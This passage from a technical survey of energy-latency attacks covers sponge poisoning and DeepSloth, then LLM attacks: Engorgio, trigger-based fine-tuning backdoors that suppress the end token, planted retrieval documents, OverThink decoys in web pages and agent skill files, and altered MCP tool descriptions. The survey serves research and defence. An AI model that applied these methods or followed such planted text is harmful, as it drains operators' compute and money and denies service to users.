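When allowed to lower accuracy or image similarity by up to 5 percentage points, SkipSponge increased energy use by 1.4 to 13.1%, again in the simulator. It was weaker than sponge poisoning on most classifiers. On VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, it added 4.0%, compared with 32.6% for sponge poisoning. It did better on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, adding 13.1% on handwritten digits compared with 4.4% for sponge poisoning. Five images were enough for SkipSponge to add 3.3% on the CIFAR-10 network.

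### DeepSloth and early exits

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked early-exit networks with DeepSloth, which makes small changes to an image that keep confidence low at every exit. They first tried existing attacks designed to cause wrong answers, and found that these often made the network finish sooner. One of them cut ResNet-56's accuracy from 87% to 1%, but most images exited earlier because the network assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

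DeepSloth therefore pushes every exit towards giving all classes the same probability. With ten classes, that is 10% each, far below any sensible threshold. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the probabilities at all the exits, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that best evens out those probabilities, and repeats. No pixel value may change by more than 3% of the full range. Hong and colleagues measured how much a network uses its exits on a scale from 0, when no image leaves early, to nearly 1, when almost all leave at the start. DeepSloth lowered this score by 90 to 100%, but a single disturbance that the attacker can add to any image lowered it by only 5 to 45%.

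The delay matters most when a device runs the first few layers itself and sends difficult images to the cloud for the rest. In this arrangement, Hong and colleagues found that DeepSloth made inference 1.5 to 5 times slower. The factor depends heavily on how many honest images already go to the cloud. Suppose that the device's own layers take 0.4 milliseconds and the trip to the cloud adds 10.6. Every attacked image then takes 11 milliseconds:

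| Honest images sent to the cloud | Average honest latency | Attacked latency | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (easy dataset) | 0.5 ms | 11 ms | 22× |
| 65% (hard dataset) | 7.3 ms | 11 ms | 1.5× |

The attacked latency is the same in both rows. The easy dataset has a larger factor only because the network was saving more time on it before the attack. An operator with a 10-millisecond deadline would miss it in both cases.

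### Defences

An operator could look for sponge poisoning by monitoring the share of positive activations in each layer. In te Lintelo and colleagues' comparison, sponge poisoning raised this share by 10 to 50% in every layer of VGG-16 and sometimes pushed it above 99%. SkipSponge changed only some layers, often by a few percentage points, so it would be much harder to spot. Monitoring also requires a trustworthy baseline. Energy ratios ranged from 0.627 to 0.767 across the clean networks in Cinà and colleagues' tests, and a victim who outsources training has no clean copy to compare against.

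Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list a 2025 attack that reduces sparsity only on inputs containing a trigger. Test data may not reveal this attack, because the network should look normal until the attacker starts sending the trigger.

Repairing the weights works better against SkipSponge than against sponge poisoning. Te Lintelo and colleagues tried fine-pruning, here setting the positive biases before ReLU to zero and then retraining briefly. On ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this cut SkipSponge's energy increase from 3.0% to 0.8% and raised accuracy from 87% to 91%. The increase from sponge poisoning stayed at about 22.6%, presumably because that attack also alters the other weights. On StarGAN, a network that edits photographs of faces, fine-pruning removed most of SkipSponge's effect but visibly damaged the pictures. Adding random noise to the main weights had almost no effect on either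 attack.

Cinà and colleagues could undo sponge poisoning by retraining with the sign of $\lambda$ reversed, which rewards zero activations. On faces, this lowered VGG-16's energy ratio from 0.984 to 0.555, below its value before the attack, and reduced accuracy by one percentage point. On road signs, the ratio fell only from 0.956 to 0.912. The repair takes about as much computation as training a new network, and the victim had outsourced training because they couldn't afford to do it themselves.

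Filtering an image by frequency removes its finest or coarsest patterns before the network receives it. Removing fine detail would probably increase energy use on zero-skipping hardware, because flatter images produce fewer zeros to skip. Filtering might remove some of DeepSloth's changes, but an attacker who knew the filter could account for it when computing them. No input filter can repair a poisoned or edited network, which uses extra energy even on clean images.

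Few of these defences have been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. Te Lintelo and colleagues use "adaptive" for a defender who knows how the attack works, and they didn't test an attacker who expected pruning. Cinà and colleagues considered a victim who refuses any network above a set energy limit. The attacker then lowers $\lambda$ until the network falls within the limit, so the limit reduces the damage without preventing the attack. Hong and colleagues tried adversarial training against DeepSloth, adding attacked images to the training data so that the network learns to handle them. Neither the standard version nor one adapted to slowdowns gave enough protection.

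An operator can always plan for the cost of the full network, but this gives up much of the benefit of the saving. For example, if inference used all of a battery's power, a battery that lasts ten hours on the clean face network would last about 6.4 hours on the poisoned one. An early-exit network can also meet a deadline by returning the answer from the last exit it reached. Honest users would then lose some accuracy on difficult images, and DeepSloth's victims would get an answer from an exit whose confidence the attack had lowered.

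## Making generative models produce longer outputs

An attacker can at most make an early-exit network run every layer. A language model has no such natural limit because it keeps running until its answer is finished, so an attacker who can prolong the answer can increase the computation per request much further.

### What a longer answer costs

A language model processes the prompt's tokens together, then generates the answer one token at a time until it produces the end-of-sequence token or reaches the output limit. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of those tokens.

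For a prompt of $n$ tokens and an answer of $m$ tokens, the cost is roughly

$$C = an + bm$$

where $a$ is the cost of reading a token and $b$ the cost of generating one. Suppose that $a$ is 1 unit, $b$ is 4, and the prompt has 100 tokens. A 500-token answer then costs 2,100 units and a 16,000-token answer 64,100, about 31 times as much.

Long answers can take more computation than this formula suggests, because every step also has to read the KV cache, which grows with the text. If reading 10,000 cached tokens takes as long as the rest of a step, generating 16,000 tokens takes about 56 times as long as generating 500. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the increase in length as a lower bound on the increase in computation.

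### The ceiling set by the output limit

If the operator limits answers to $L$ tokens and a normal answer has $m$, an attack on a single answer can multiply the number of generated tokens by at most

$$A_{\max} = \frac{L}{m}$$

If a service limits outputs to 16,000 tokens and a normal answer has 500, an attack can lengthen the answer by a factor of at most 32. If the normal answer has 50 tokens, the maximum factor is 320. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the limit, its reported factor depends largely on how the operator configured the service.

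Operators have raised their limits on output length to serve customers better. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives limits of 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8,192 for GPT-4 and 16,384 for GPT-4o. If a normal answer is 500 tokens, the longest output an attack can cause rose from about 8 times that length to about 33 times, without any improvement in the attacks.

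The ceiling on output length also provides a check on published slowdown factors. Gu and colleagues report that the AutoDoS attack made a service respond more than 250 times as slowly. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and equal time per token, longer answers could explain the whole slowdown only if normal answers had 64 tokens or fewer. Otherwise, part of the delay must come from something else, such as slower token generation or requests waiting in a queue.

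### Asking for a long answer

The simplest attack is to ask for a long answer, but this often fails. Gao and colleagues wrote 125 requests for long outputs, such as repeating a word, counting, or writing an article of up to 16,000 words. None of the seven models they tested averaged more than 2,000 tokens. GPT-4o averaged about 440, and GPT-4 answered requests to repeat a word with about ten tokens. Counting worked better on GPT-3.5, which usually reached its limit of 4,096 tokens.

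Gao and colleagues suspected that models rarely write answers longer than the ones in their fine-tuning data. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that included one long repetitive answer. The longer that answer was, the more the model wrote when asked to repeat something. Its answers to the other kinds of request stayed the same length.

### Delaying the end-of-sequence token

An attacker can instead look for an input that makes the end-of-sequence token unlikely. Suppose, as a simplification, that this token has the same probability $p$ at every step. The chance that an answer continues for at least $m$ tokens is then $(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is 0.2%, about 13% of answers reach 1,024 tokens. If the attacker lowers $p$ to 0.01%, about 90% do, but only 19% reach 16,384 because the small chance of stopping at each step adds up.

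NMTSloth, a white-box attack from 2022, applied this idea to translation software. It searches for a tiny change to a sentence, such as one altered character, that delays the end-of-sequence token until the translation reaches the output limit. In the reported tests on three public systems, changing a single character or token increased CPU processing time by 85% to 3,153%. The largest increase is a factor of about 33, roughly what would result if a 17-token translation ran to a limit of 550 tokens. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens.

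Small typing errors seem to work less well on later models. When Dong and colleagues tested LLMEffiChecker, which extends NMTSloth's method to language models, on the chat model Samantha, the answers averaged 173 tokens, compared with 314 for normal prompts.

Dong and colleagues' attack, Engorgio, builds a whole prompt instead of altering an existing one. The attacker needs a copy of the model. Text is harder to optimise than an image because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change gradually. Engorgio therefore represents each position in the prompt as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The attacker adjusts the weights by following a gradient, then picks the most heavily weighted token at each position.

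The search covers both the prompt and a possible continuation. It minimises the probability of the end-of-sequence token, summed over all $S$ positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{esc}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} P_i(\text{end})$$

The sum includes every position because the attacker can't predict where the model would otherwise stop. A second term favours text that the model is likely to write, so that the real answer stays close to the planned continuation. The attacker then keeps only the first 32 tokens as the prompt. Gu and colleagues report that making one prompt for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes about 165 seconds on a single H100 GPU, and the attacker can reuse the prompt.

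The table shows average lengths, including the prompt of about 32 tokens, from Dong and colleagues' white-box tests. "Sponge" refers to prompts made with Shumailov and colleagues' earlier method.

| Model | Limit | Normal | Sponge | Engorgio | Runs that reached the limit | Factor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 1,278 | 2,019 | 95% | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 819 | 901 | 1,024 | 100% | 1.3× | 1.3× |
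| Koala | 1,024 | 358 | 432 | 1,024 | 100% | 2.9× | 2.9× |
| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 600 | 789 | 60% | 2.5× | 3.3× |
| Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 155 | 944 | 89% | 4.1× | 4.4× |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 285 | 3,952 | 95% | 12.6× | 13.1× |

Engorgio produces outputs close to the token limit on most of these models. The factor of 13 increase in length in the study's abstract comes from Samantha with the higher limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the attack makes Samantha's outputs 4.1 times as long as normal. On LLaMA-2-7B, the attack succeeds every time but lengthens outputs by only a quarter, because that model already writes long answers to normal prompts.

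The results for the chat models also depend on a low temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Crafted prompts for StableLM produced an average of 1,022 tokens at a temperature of 0.1, but 514 at 0.7. Putting an ordinary instruction to write at length in front of the crafted prompt raised the average back up to 885. Many services let the user choose the temperature, so an attacker could set it low.

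An attacker who has no copy of the model has to make the prompt on a different one. Gu and colleagues report that Engorgio prompts made on a base model make the answers of its fine-tuned versions only 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. *ThinkTrap* (2025) found that prompts optimised on a small Llama model were largely ineffective on the unrelated models Gemini 2.0, Kimi v2 and two from Mistral.

### Trapping the model in repetition

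Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves even without an attacker. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) calls this "recurrent generation" and compares it to an infinite loop in a program. The model predicts each token from the text so far, and text that has repeated the same phrase five times is likely to continue with a sixth. Each repetition makes another more likely and the end-of-sequence token less likely.

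The LoopLLM attack searches for prompts that start such a loop. Once the loop is running, the attacker needs no other way to keep the end-of-sequence token unlikely. Gu and colleagues report that LoopLLM's outputs reached over 90% of the maximum length, compared with about 20% for methods that only delay the end-of-sequence token.

That 20% is far below what Dong and colleagues measured for Engorgio. Part of the difference may be because they used fairly low limits and ran the main tests of several chat models at a temperature of 0.1. LoopLLM also optimises prompts on several models at once. Gu and colleagues report that this improved transfer to commercial models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by roughly 40%.

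### Images, video and speech

Models that describe pictures also write one token at a time, so an attacker can lengthen their answers by altering the picture. The Verbose Images attack does this with small changes to the pixels. According to *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker optimises these changes to delay the end-of-sequence token, increase uncertainty about each next token, and increase variety among the tokens. The last two make the model less likely to produce a short, conventional caption.

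Gu and colleagues report that Verbose Images lengthened answers by average factors of 7.9 and 8.6 on two image collections, MS-COCO and ImageNet, across four models. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) later tested the attack on one of these models, InstructBLIP, with 200 images from each collection:

| Images | Tokens | Time (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 86 → 332 (3.9×) | 4.9 → 17.8 (3.6×) | 429 → 1,242 (2.9×) |
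| ImageNet | 73 → 452 (6.2×) | 4.0 → 23.7 (6.0×) | 357 → 1,612 (4.5×) |

Random noise left the output length almost unchanged, so the increase comes from the specific pixel changes rather than from any disturbance to the image. Energy use rose proportionally less than the number of tokens, probably because the model processes the image only once, however much it writes.

Image attacks are weaker when the attacker has no access to the victim's model. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024) found that altered images and videos still lengthened the answers of other models, but by less than in the white-box tests. Gu and colleagues' VLMInferSlow, which needs only the model's responses, made outputs at most 128% longer.

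Video models are harder to attack with small pixel changes because they sample frames and combine information across them, which dilutes the changes. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *VIDDoS* that the Verbose Images attack had almost no effect on video models. Their own attack replaces a small area of every frame, usually in a corner, with a fixed patch. The attacker optimises the patch once, using a copy of the model, and can then add it to new videos without further computation.

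In the strongest result, the attack lengthened Video-LLaVA's answers to yes-or-no questions about driving videos from 2 tokens to an average of 411, a factor of about 206. The 512-token limit capped the possible increase at a factor of 256. The longer answers were still shorter than many ordinary chatbot replies, but the time per answer rose from 0.4 to 11.5 seconds, and in a car that delay matters more than the token count.

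Several of the VidDoS figures need care. Tang and colleagues report that latency for another model, Qwen3-VL, rose about 15-fold, but this figure appears to be the increase in seconds per answer (15.4). Latency rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, or about 97-fold. Token counts for that model also ranged from 173 to 511 across tests on the same driving dataset. A patch optimised on one driving dataset produced 487 tokens on another, but only 63 on general videos.

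Speech software that generates its output step by step has the same weakness. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called TTSlow used altered text to lengthen generation in text-to-speech systems up to fivefold. SlothSpeech, an attack on speech recognition, added small disturbances to recordings and made recognition take up to 40 times as long.

### Image generators with a fixed number of steps

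An image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. The number of steps is usually a setting, such as 30, and every step processes a grid of the same size. A prompt can't change how many steps the model takes. A user may be able to request more steps or a larger picture, but the operator can see these settings before the job starts and can limit or charge for them.

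This changes if the operator speeds up generation with a method whose benefit depends on the picture. Some systems cache results from one step and reuse them in the next when little has changed. An attacker might look for prompts that keep the picture changing between steps, so the system can reuse less. As with skipped zeros, the attack could at most remove the speedup.

Diffusion software that adapts its step count could also be open to attack. AntiNODE, an attack included in a survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, targets image classifiers built around a differential equation. The software solves the equation in steps and takes smaller ones where the solution is difficult. AntiNODE alters the input to force smaller steps, which Gu and colleagues report increased latency by 335%. Diffusion software can use similar solvers, so the same approach might increase its step count, up to any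 maximum the operator sets. Both possibilities are inferences from how the systems work.

### Fine-tuning data that teaches endless output

Models learn when an answer is complete from fine-tuning examples, which normally end with an end-of-sequence token. An attacker who can poison this data can teach the model to keep generating instead, without having to search for an unusual prompt.

Gao and colleagues tested a data-poisoning attack on OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service in 2024. The service required at least ten examples, so they supplied nine ordinary ones and one poisoned example that answered a request for repetition with text as long as the model's output limit. They controlled the examples but not the training method. The poisoned example cost less than $1.

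The researchers then sent 100 requests to repeat various characters. GPT-4o fine-tuned on ten clean examples produced an average of 489 tokens per answer, while the poisoned version averaged the full limit of 16,384, or 33.5 times as many. For GPT-4o mini, poisoning made the answers 28 times as long. If output tokens cost $10 per million, an answer from the poisoned GPT-4o would cost about 16 cents instead of half a cent. Answers to ordinary questions kept the same quality and length, so a routine check of the model would probably not reveal the poisoning.

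However, the effect was narrow. When asked to repeat any character, the poisoned model ignored the requested number of repetitions, but it still answered requests for articles or code at normal length. Poisoning with a single example containing a long article or program also failed to produce endless output. Honest users seldom ask for thousands of repetitions, so the attacker would normally have to send the repetition requests as well as poison the model.

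A hidden trigger removes this restriction. Gao and colleagues also considered an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it. They poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning examples by adding a short phrase to the question and removing the end-of-sequence token from the answer. The table shows the average output length in tokens when ordinary questions contained the phrase, again with a limit of 16,384.

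| Model | Clean fine-tuning | End token removed | Removed, with a repetitive answer | Removed, with a penalty on the end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Removing the end-of-sequence token from the poisoned answers was not enough on three of the four models, because they had already learned when to stop and 99% of the new examples still reinforced this. The attack worked much better when the poisoned answer began a pattern that the model could continue indefinitely, such as a repeated letter. Repetitive answers of just over five tokens were long enough for the full effect.

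The last column requires control over the training method. For poisoned examples, the attacker adds a term to the normal training loss $\mathcal{L}_2$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P_i(\text{end})$$

Here $K$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this loss lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position. Dropping the normal loss for these examples still gave endless output, but also roughly doubled the length of clean answers, which an operator might notice.

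The attack needed very little poisoned data. On LLaMA-2-7B, the penalty method reached the full output limit with one poisoned example in a thousand, and repetitive answers still gave about 3,900 tokens. Removing the end-of-sequence token began to work when 5% of the data was poisoned, with outputs averaging 2,122 tokens. More poison also made the attack easier to detect, because at 10% the penalty method made clean answers about three times as long.

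Who is affected depends on the trigger. Only the attacker is likely to use a rare string, but an ordinary phrase would also make queries from honest users who happen to type it consume more resources.

### Whether the poisoning survives safety tuning

Developers often train a model further to make it safer, and this might remove the poisoning. Gu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that endless-output poisoning survives safety tuning based on human feedback. But Gao and colleagues' October 2024 paper reports no such test; they measured the models directly after the poisoned fine-tuning.

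The closest evidence comes from pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model first learns from a large body of text. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes experiments in which simple denial-of-service poisoning during pre-training persisted through later safety training, even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned. However, "denial of service" in work on pre-training can mean that a trigger makes the model write nonsense, which may be short.

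Endless-output poisoning would plausibly persist through safety tuning as well. Safety tuning adds many examples of answers that end properly, but if none cont
ains the trigger, the model may not unlearn its response to it. Confirming this would require measuring the same poisoned model's output length before and after safety tuning.

### Documents that lengthen the answer

Many services look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt before the model answers. An attacker who can add a document to the collection being searched can affect the answer without altering the model or sending a request. The document must be similar enough to the expected questions for the search to find it, and its content must lead the model to write at length.

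Gu and colleagues describe RA-ICA, an attack of this kind that raised token use by up to 13.1 times, succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, and left the answers correct. At that maximum, a 500-token answer would grow to about 6,550 tokens. The user might see only a correct but long-winded reply. The attack fails if the service never adds the attacker's document to its collection, ranks other documents above it, or filters it out as untrustworthy.

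DrainCode applies the same idea to software that retrieves code samples to help a model write programs. Gu and colleagues report that it makes outputs 3 to 10 times as long, while 95 to 99% of the programs still pass their tests. Yet latency rises by only 85% and energy use by 49%. If each token takes the same time, the rise in latency implies that generation took about 43% of the original response time for a threefold increase in length, or about 9% for a tenfold increase. The token count may therefore greatly overstate how much such an attack slows a service, so operators should measure the delay directly.

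## Inflating reasoning and tool use in language-model agents

When an attack lengthens an answer, the user can see the extra text. But reasoning models also generate text that users rarely see, and agents run a model many times to finish one job. An attacker can therefore add a lot of computation while the reply stays an ordinary length.

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This working, the reasoning trace, can include false starts, checks and corrections, and its length depends on the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost per request as

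$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{reason}} + L_{\text{out}})$$

where the three lengths count the tokens in the prompt, the trace and the answer, and $\kappa$ is the average cost per token. A 50-token question might need 300 tokens of reasoning and 100 of answer, or 450 in total. If the reasoning grows to 8,000 tokens, the total becomes 8,150, about 18 times as much, and the user still receives a 100-token answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the reasoning tokens, so identical answers can differ greatly in cost without any visible sign.

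In an agent, the model's output also determines which tools the agent calls and when it stops. An attacker can lengthen the reasoning, individual tool calls, or the chain of calls.

### How the cost of a session grows

Because an agent usually carries earlier calls and results into each new model call, its input grows throughout the session. If the instructions and task take $s$ tokens and each call with its result adds $d$, the input over $n$ model calls comes to

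$$I(n) = ns + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The table shows the results for $s = 3{,}000$ and $d = 2{,}000$, with assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The model writes 300 of the $d$ tokens, and the tool returns the rest. In the last column, the service caches text it has already processed and charges a tenth of the input price to read it again.

| Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Cost with caching |
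|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35,000 | 1,500 | $0.13 | $0.06 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 3,000 | $0.41 | $0.14 |
| 20 | 440,000 | 6,000 | $1.41 | $0.33 |
| 40 | 1,680,000 | 12,000 | $5.22 | $0.90 |

Going from 10 calls to 40 quadruples the output but raises the cost 13-fold, or 6.6-fold with caching. Measurements of real coding agents fit this pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat, and that input tokens account for most of the cost even with caching.

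An attack also adds more input tokens the earlier it occurs, because every later call rereads the planted text. If a planted tool result adds 10,000 tokens after the second of 20 model calls, the model reads them 18 times, for a total of 180,000 input tokens. The same text planted after the nineteenth call adds only 10,000, because the model reads it once.

Token use also varies widely without an attack. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same set of tasks.

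### Decoy problems in public content

OverThink targets applications that read text from strangers, such as a chatbot that looks up web pages or a coding agent that opens other people's software projects. The attacker adds a decoy problem to a page or file. The model works on the decoy in its reasoning trace, then answers the user's question, ideally for the attacker as well as it would have without the decoy. The attacker sends no request, as with the planted documents that lengthen answers, and the application's developer or user pays for the tokens.

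Problems that people find easier can make better decoys than harder ones. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suspect that a problem with many small, checkable steps prolongs reasoning because the model can find mistakes, go back and try again.

The attacker starts with a suitable problem, has a language model write variants, measures how much reasoning each one causes, and uses those that cause the most as examples for the next round. The planted text also needs to give the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy while keeping the decoy out of the answer. A "context-agnostic" decoy uses the same text on any page, and a "context-aware" one fits a particular page's subject.

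Kumar and colleagues tested the context-agnostic version on nine reasoning models: o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, Grok, and a model from the company Mistral. The largest increase, 46-fold, came from o1 on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short Wikipedia passages. These are o1's results on every task:

| Task | Honest reasoning tokens | With decoy | Factor | Accuracy |
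|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% → 100% |
| Longer web pages (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% → 95% |
| Placing objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% → 30% |
| Assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% → 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% → 72% |

The decoy adds 6,000 to 7,500 tokens regardless of the task. The factor is 46 on SQuAD because the questions there need so little reasoning without the decoy.

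The cost can also rise much less than the amount of reasoning, because the application pays for the model to read the page as well. On FreshQA, o1 reads about 7,300 tokens per question. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the 13-fold increase in reasoning on FreshQA raises the bill only 3.7-fold. On SQuAD, where the passages are short, the bill rises 33-fold.

The decoy affected some models less. It made DeepSeek-R1 reason only one to two times as long on the last three tasks in the table, and Mistral's model had the smallest increases on the other two. Accuracy usually changed by a few percentage points in either direction, though Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries.

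The context-aware version is stronger than the context-agnostic one on the same questions. In a smaller test on 50 FreshQA questions, it raised reasoning to 13,600 tokens on GPT-5 (24.2×) and 6,800 on DeepSeek-R1 (12.5×), while the context-agnostic version reached 3,600 and 3,200. Searching for better variants raised the context-aware results to 15,500 and 12,800 tokens (27.7× and 23.3×), but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy then fell from 90% to 80%, and more of its answers addressed the decoy. The GPT-5 factors are calculated from an average of 560 tokens without the attack, but the results table lists 640, which would lower 24.2× to 21×.

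The context-agnostic decoy adds about 3 cents to a FreshQA question at $10 per million tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5. A poisoned page would have to affect 100,000 answers to add about $3,000 in spending, but the attacker has to edit it only once.

Newer models have not shown more resistance. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both averaged 560 tokens without an attack, but under attack o3-mini produced 2,180 and GPT-5 produced 3,610. Setting a model to reason less does reduce the total under attack, which fell from 10,180 to 4,940 tokens on o1 at low effort. The ratio of attacked to normal token use still rose from 12.6 to 14.3, because normal reasoning shrank by a larger proportion.

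Kumar and colleagues also poisoned files that coding agents read while building small applications. The decoy worked best in "skill" files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of task:

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 (4.3×) | 2,657 → 9,929 (3.7×) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 (2.8×) | 2,495 → 10,545 (4.2×) |
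| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 (12.7×) | 182 → 389 (2.1×) |

All the finished programs passed their tests. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three, but this is true only of its reasoning. Its output grew by a larger factor than Codex's, because agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy instead of reasoning through it.

### Puzzles that prolong reasoning

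An attacker with an account can send a demanding question directly. Many subscriptions charge a fixed fee and limit the number of messages, so a question that takes 20,000 tokens to answer costs the attacker no more than one that takes 200.

ReasoningBomb trains a language model to write such questions, rewarding it for questions predicted to cause long reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to make this prediction from the internal values that a local model computes while reading the question, so the local model never has to write a response. Generating a victim model's full response to each candidate question would slow training as the attack improved. In the researchers' timing test, seven increasingly effective questions took from 23 to 191 seconds each.

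Liu and colleagues report about 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. That figure probably covers only the small network, because reading the weights of the 32-billion-parameter local model from memory would take several milliseconds on their eight GPUs. The method is still thousands of times faster than waiting for a full response. Its predictions are rough, correlating at 0.56 with the true lengths on questions outside its training data, but training only requires estimating which of several candidates is likely to do better. A second reward, for variety, stops the attacking model from repeating the same puzzle.

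The victims were seven open models and three commercial ones. With questions of at most 256 tokens, they produced an average of 18,759 completion tokens, which include the reasoning and the answer. Liu and colleagues describe this as six to seven times the length for honest queries, but the factor depends on which queries serve as the baseline:

| Honest baseline | Average completion tokens | Factor |
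|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 16× |
| Everyday reasoning puzzles (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 4.4× |
| Average of the two | 2,713 | 6.9× |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 1.6× |

A service that already handles many mathematics problems would face a modest increase per request. On Kimi-K2, the attack produced fewer tokens than the competition problems did.

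The abstract also gives an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is a request's completion tokens divided by its own input tokens. This isn't an amplification factor, because it doesn't compare the attack with an honest job. It also comes from a different version of the attack, whose questions averaged about 60 tokens and produced 17,096 tokens of output. By the same measure, an honest AIME problem has a ratio of about 97, and a ten-token request for a 4,000-token essay would have one of 400. When the attack questions averaged 375 tokens, the ratio fell to 46.8, although the output rose slightly to 17,570 tokens. The ratio matters to an attacker who wants to send little text, but the victim's computation depends mostly on the output.

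Results also vary with the test. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb barely increased o1's reasoning on FreshQA, from 920 to about 1,100 tokens. Liu and colleagues measured only 7,928 completion tokens from an attack they call ICL, whose description matches OverThink. Probably neither attack works well outside the setting it was designed for, which is a direct question for ReasoningBomb and text inside a retrieved page for OverThink.

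In a May 2026 study of reasoning attacks, Wang and colleagues made questions harder by damaging their logic. They split ordinary mathematics problems into premises and a final question, then used a genetic algorithm to swap questions or premises between problems, delete premises and add unrelated ones. For example, a problem about apples might end by asking for the speed of a train. The result may have no answer, and a reasoning model tends to keep reconsidering it instead of pointing out that something is missing.

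The algorithm scores each problem by the length of the response and the number of words in it that signal hesitation or second thoughts. It keeps ten problems at a time and runs for five generations, which takes about 60 queries per model. Wang and colleagues used three collections of problems and four models. The table gives the average number of output tokens on MATH, the hardest collection. In the table, "premise missing" refers to problems from which people had removed a condition by hand.

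| Model | Original | Premise missing | Genetic algorithm | Factor over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 | 24.8× |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 | 3.6× |
| o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 | 3.9× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 | 4.2× |

The 26.1-fold increase in the abstract compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response to an original problem, 467 tokens, with its longest response to an attack, 12,206 tokens. For the other three models, the average increase is about fourfold. Leaving out a premise accounts for much of the effect, and the genetic algorithm lengthens responses by a further factor of 1.4 to 2. The averages also come from the final generation, after the algorithm has selected problems for response length.

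An attacker can run the search on a small open model and then use the resulting questions on other models. On the easier SVAMP problems, questions evolved on Qwen3-14B made the four target models write 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as normal. These ratios are uncertain because DeepSeek-R1's baseline average on SVAMP is 685 tokens in this test but 202 in the main one.

### Tool descriptions that lengthen a task

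Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a tool server to describe its functions and return results. The model relies on these descriptions, which are ordinary text, to use the tools. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls such a server and alters only its text.

The attack alters a tool server's text but keeps the function names, and the server eventually returns the correct result. Before that, the altered text leads the agent to call the same tool several times and write a long passage with each call. Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose small edits to the text, and an automated search kept the edits that lengthened sessions while still letting the agent complete its task. On Qwen-3-32B, the average output was 37,425 tokens with a hand-written version of the text and 65,273 with the version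 found by the search.

They tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks. The table shows average output tokens per task. The final column gives the share of tasks completed with the honest server, followed by the share in which the attack worked and the agent also completed the task.

| Model and collection | Honest | Attacked | Factor | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 84% → 78% |
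| Mistral Large, ToolBench | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 91% → 81% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B, ToolBench | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 87% → 79% |
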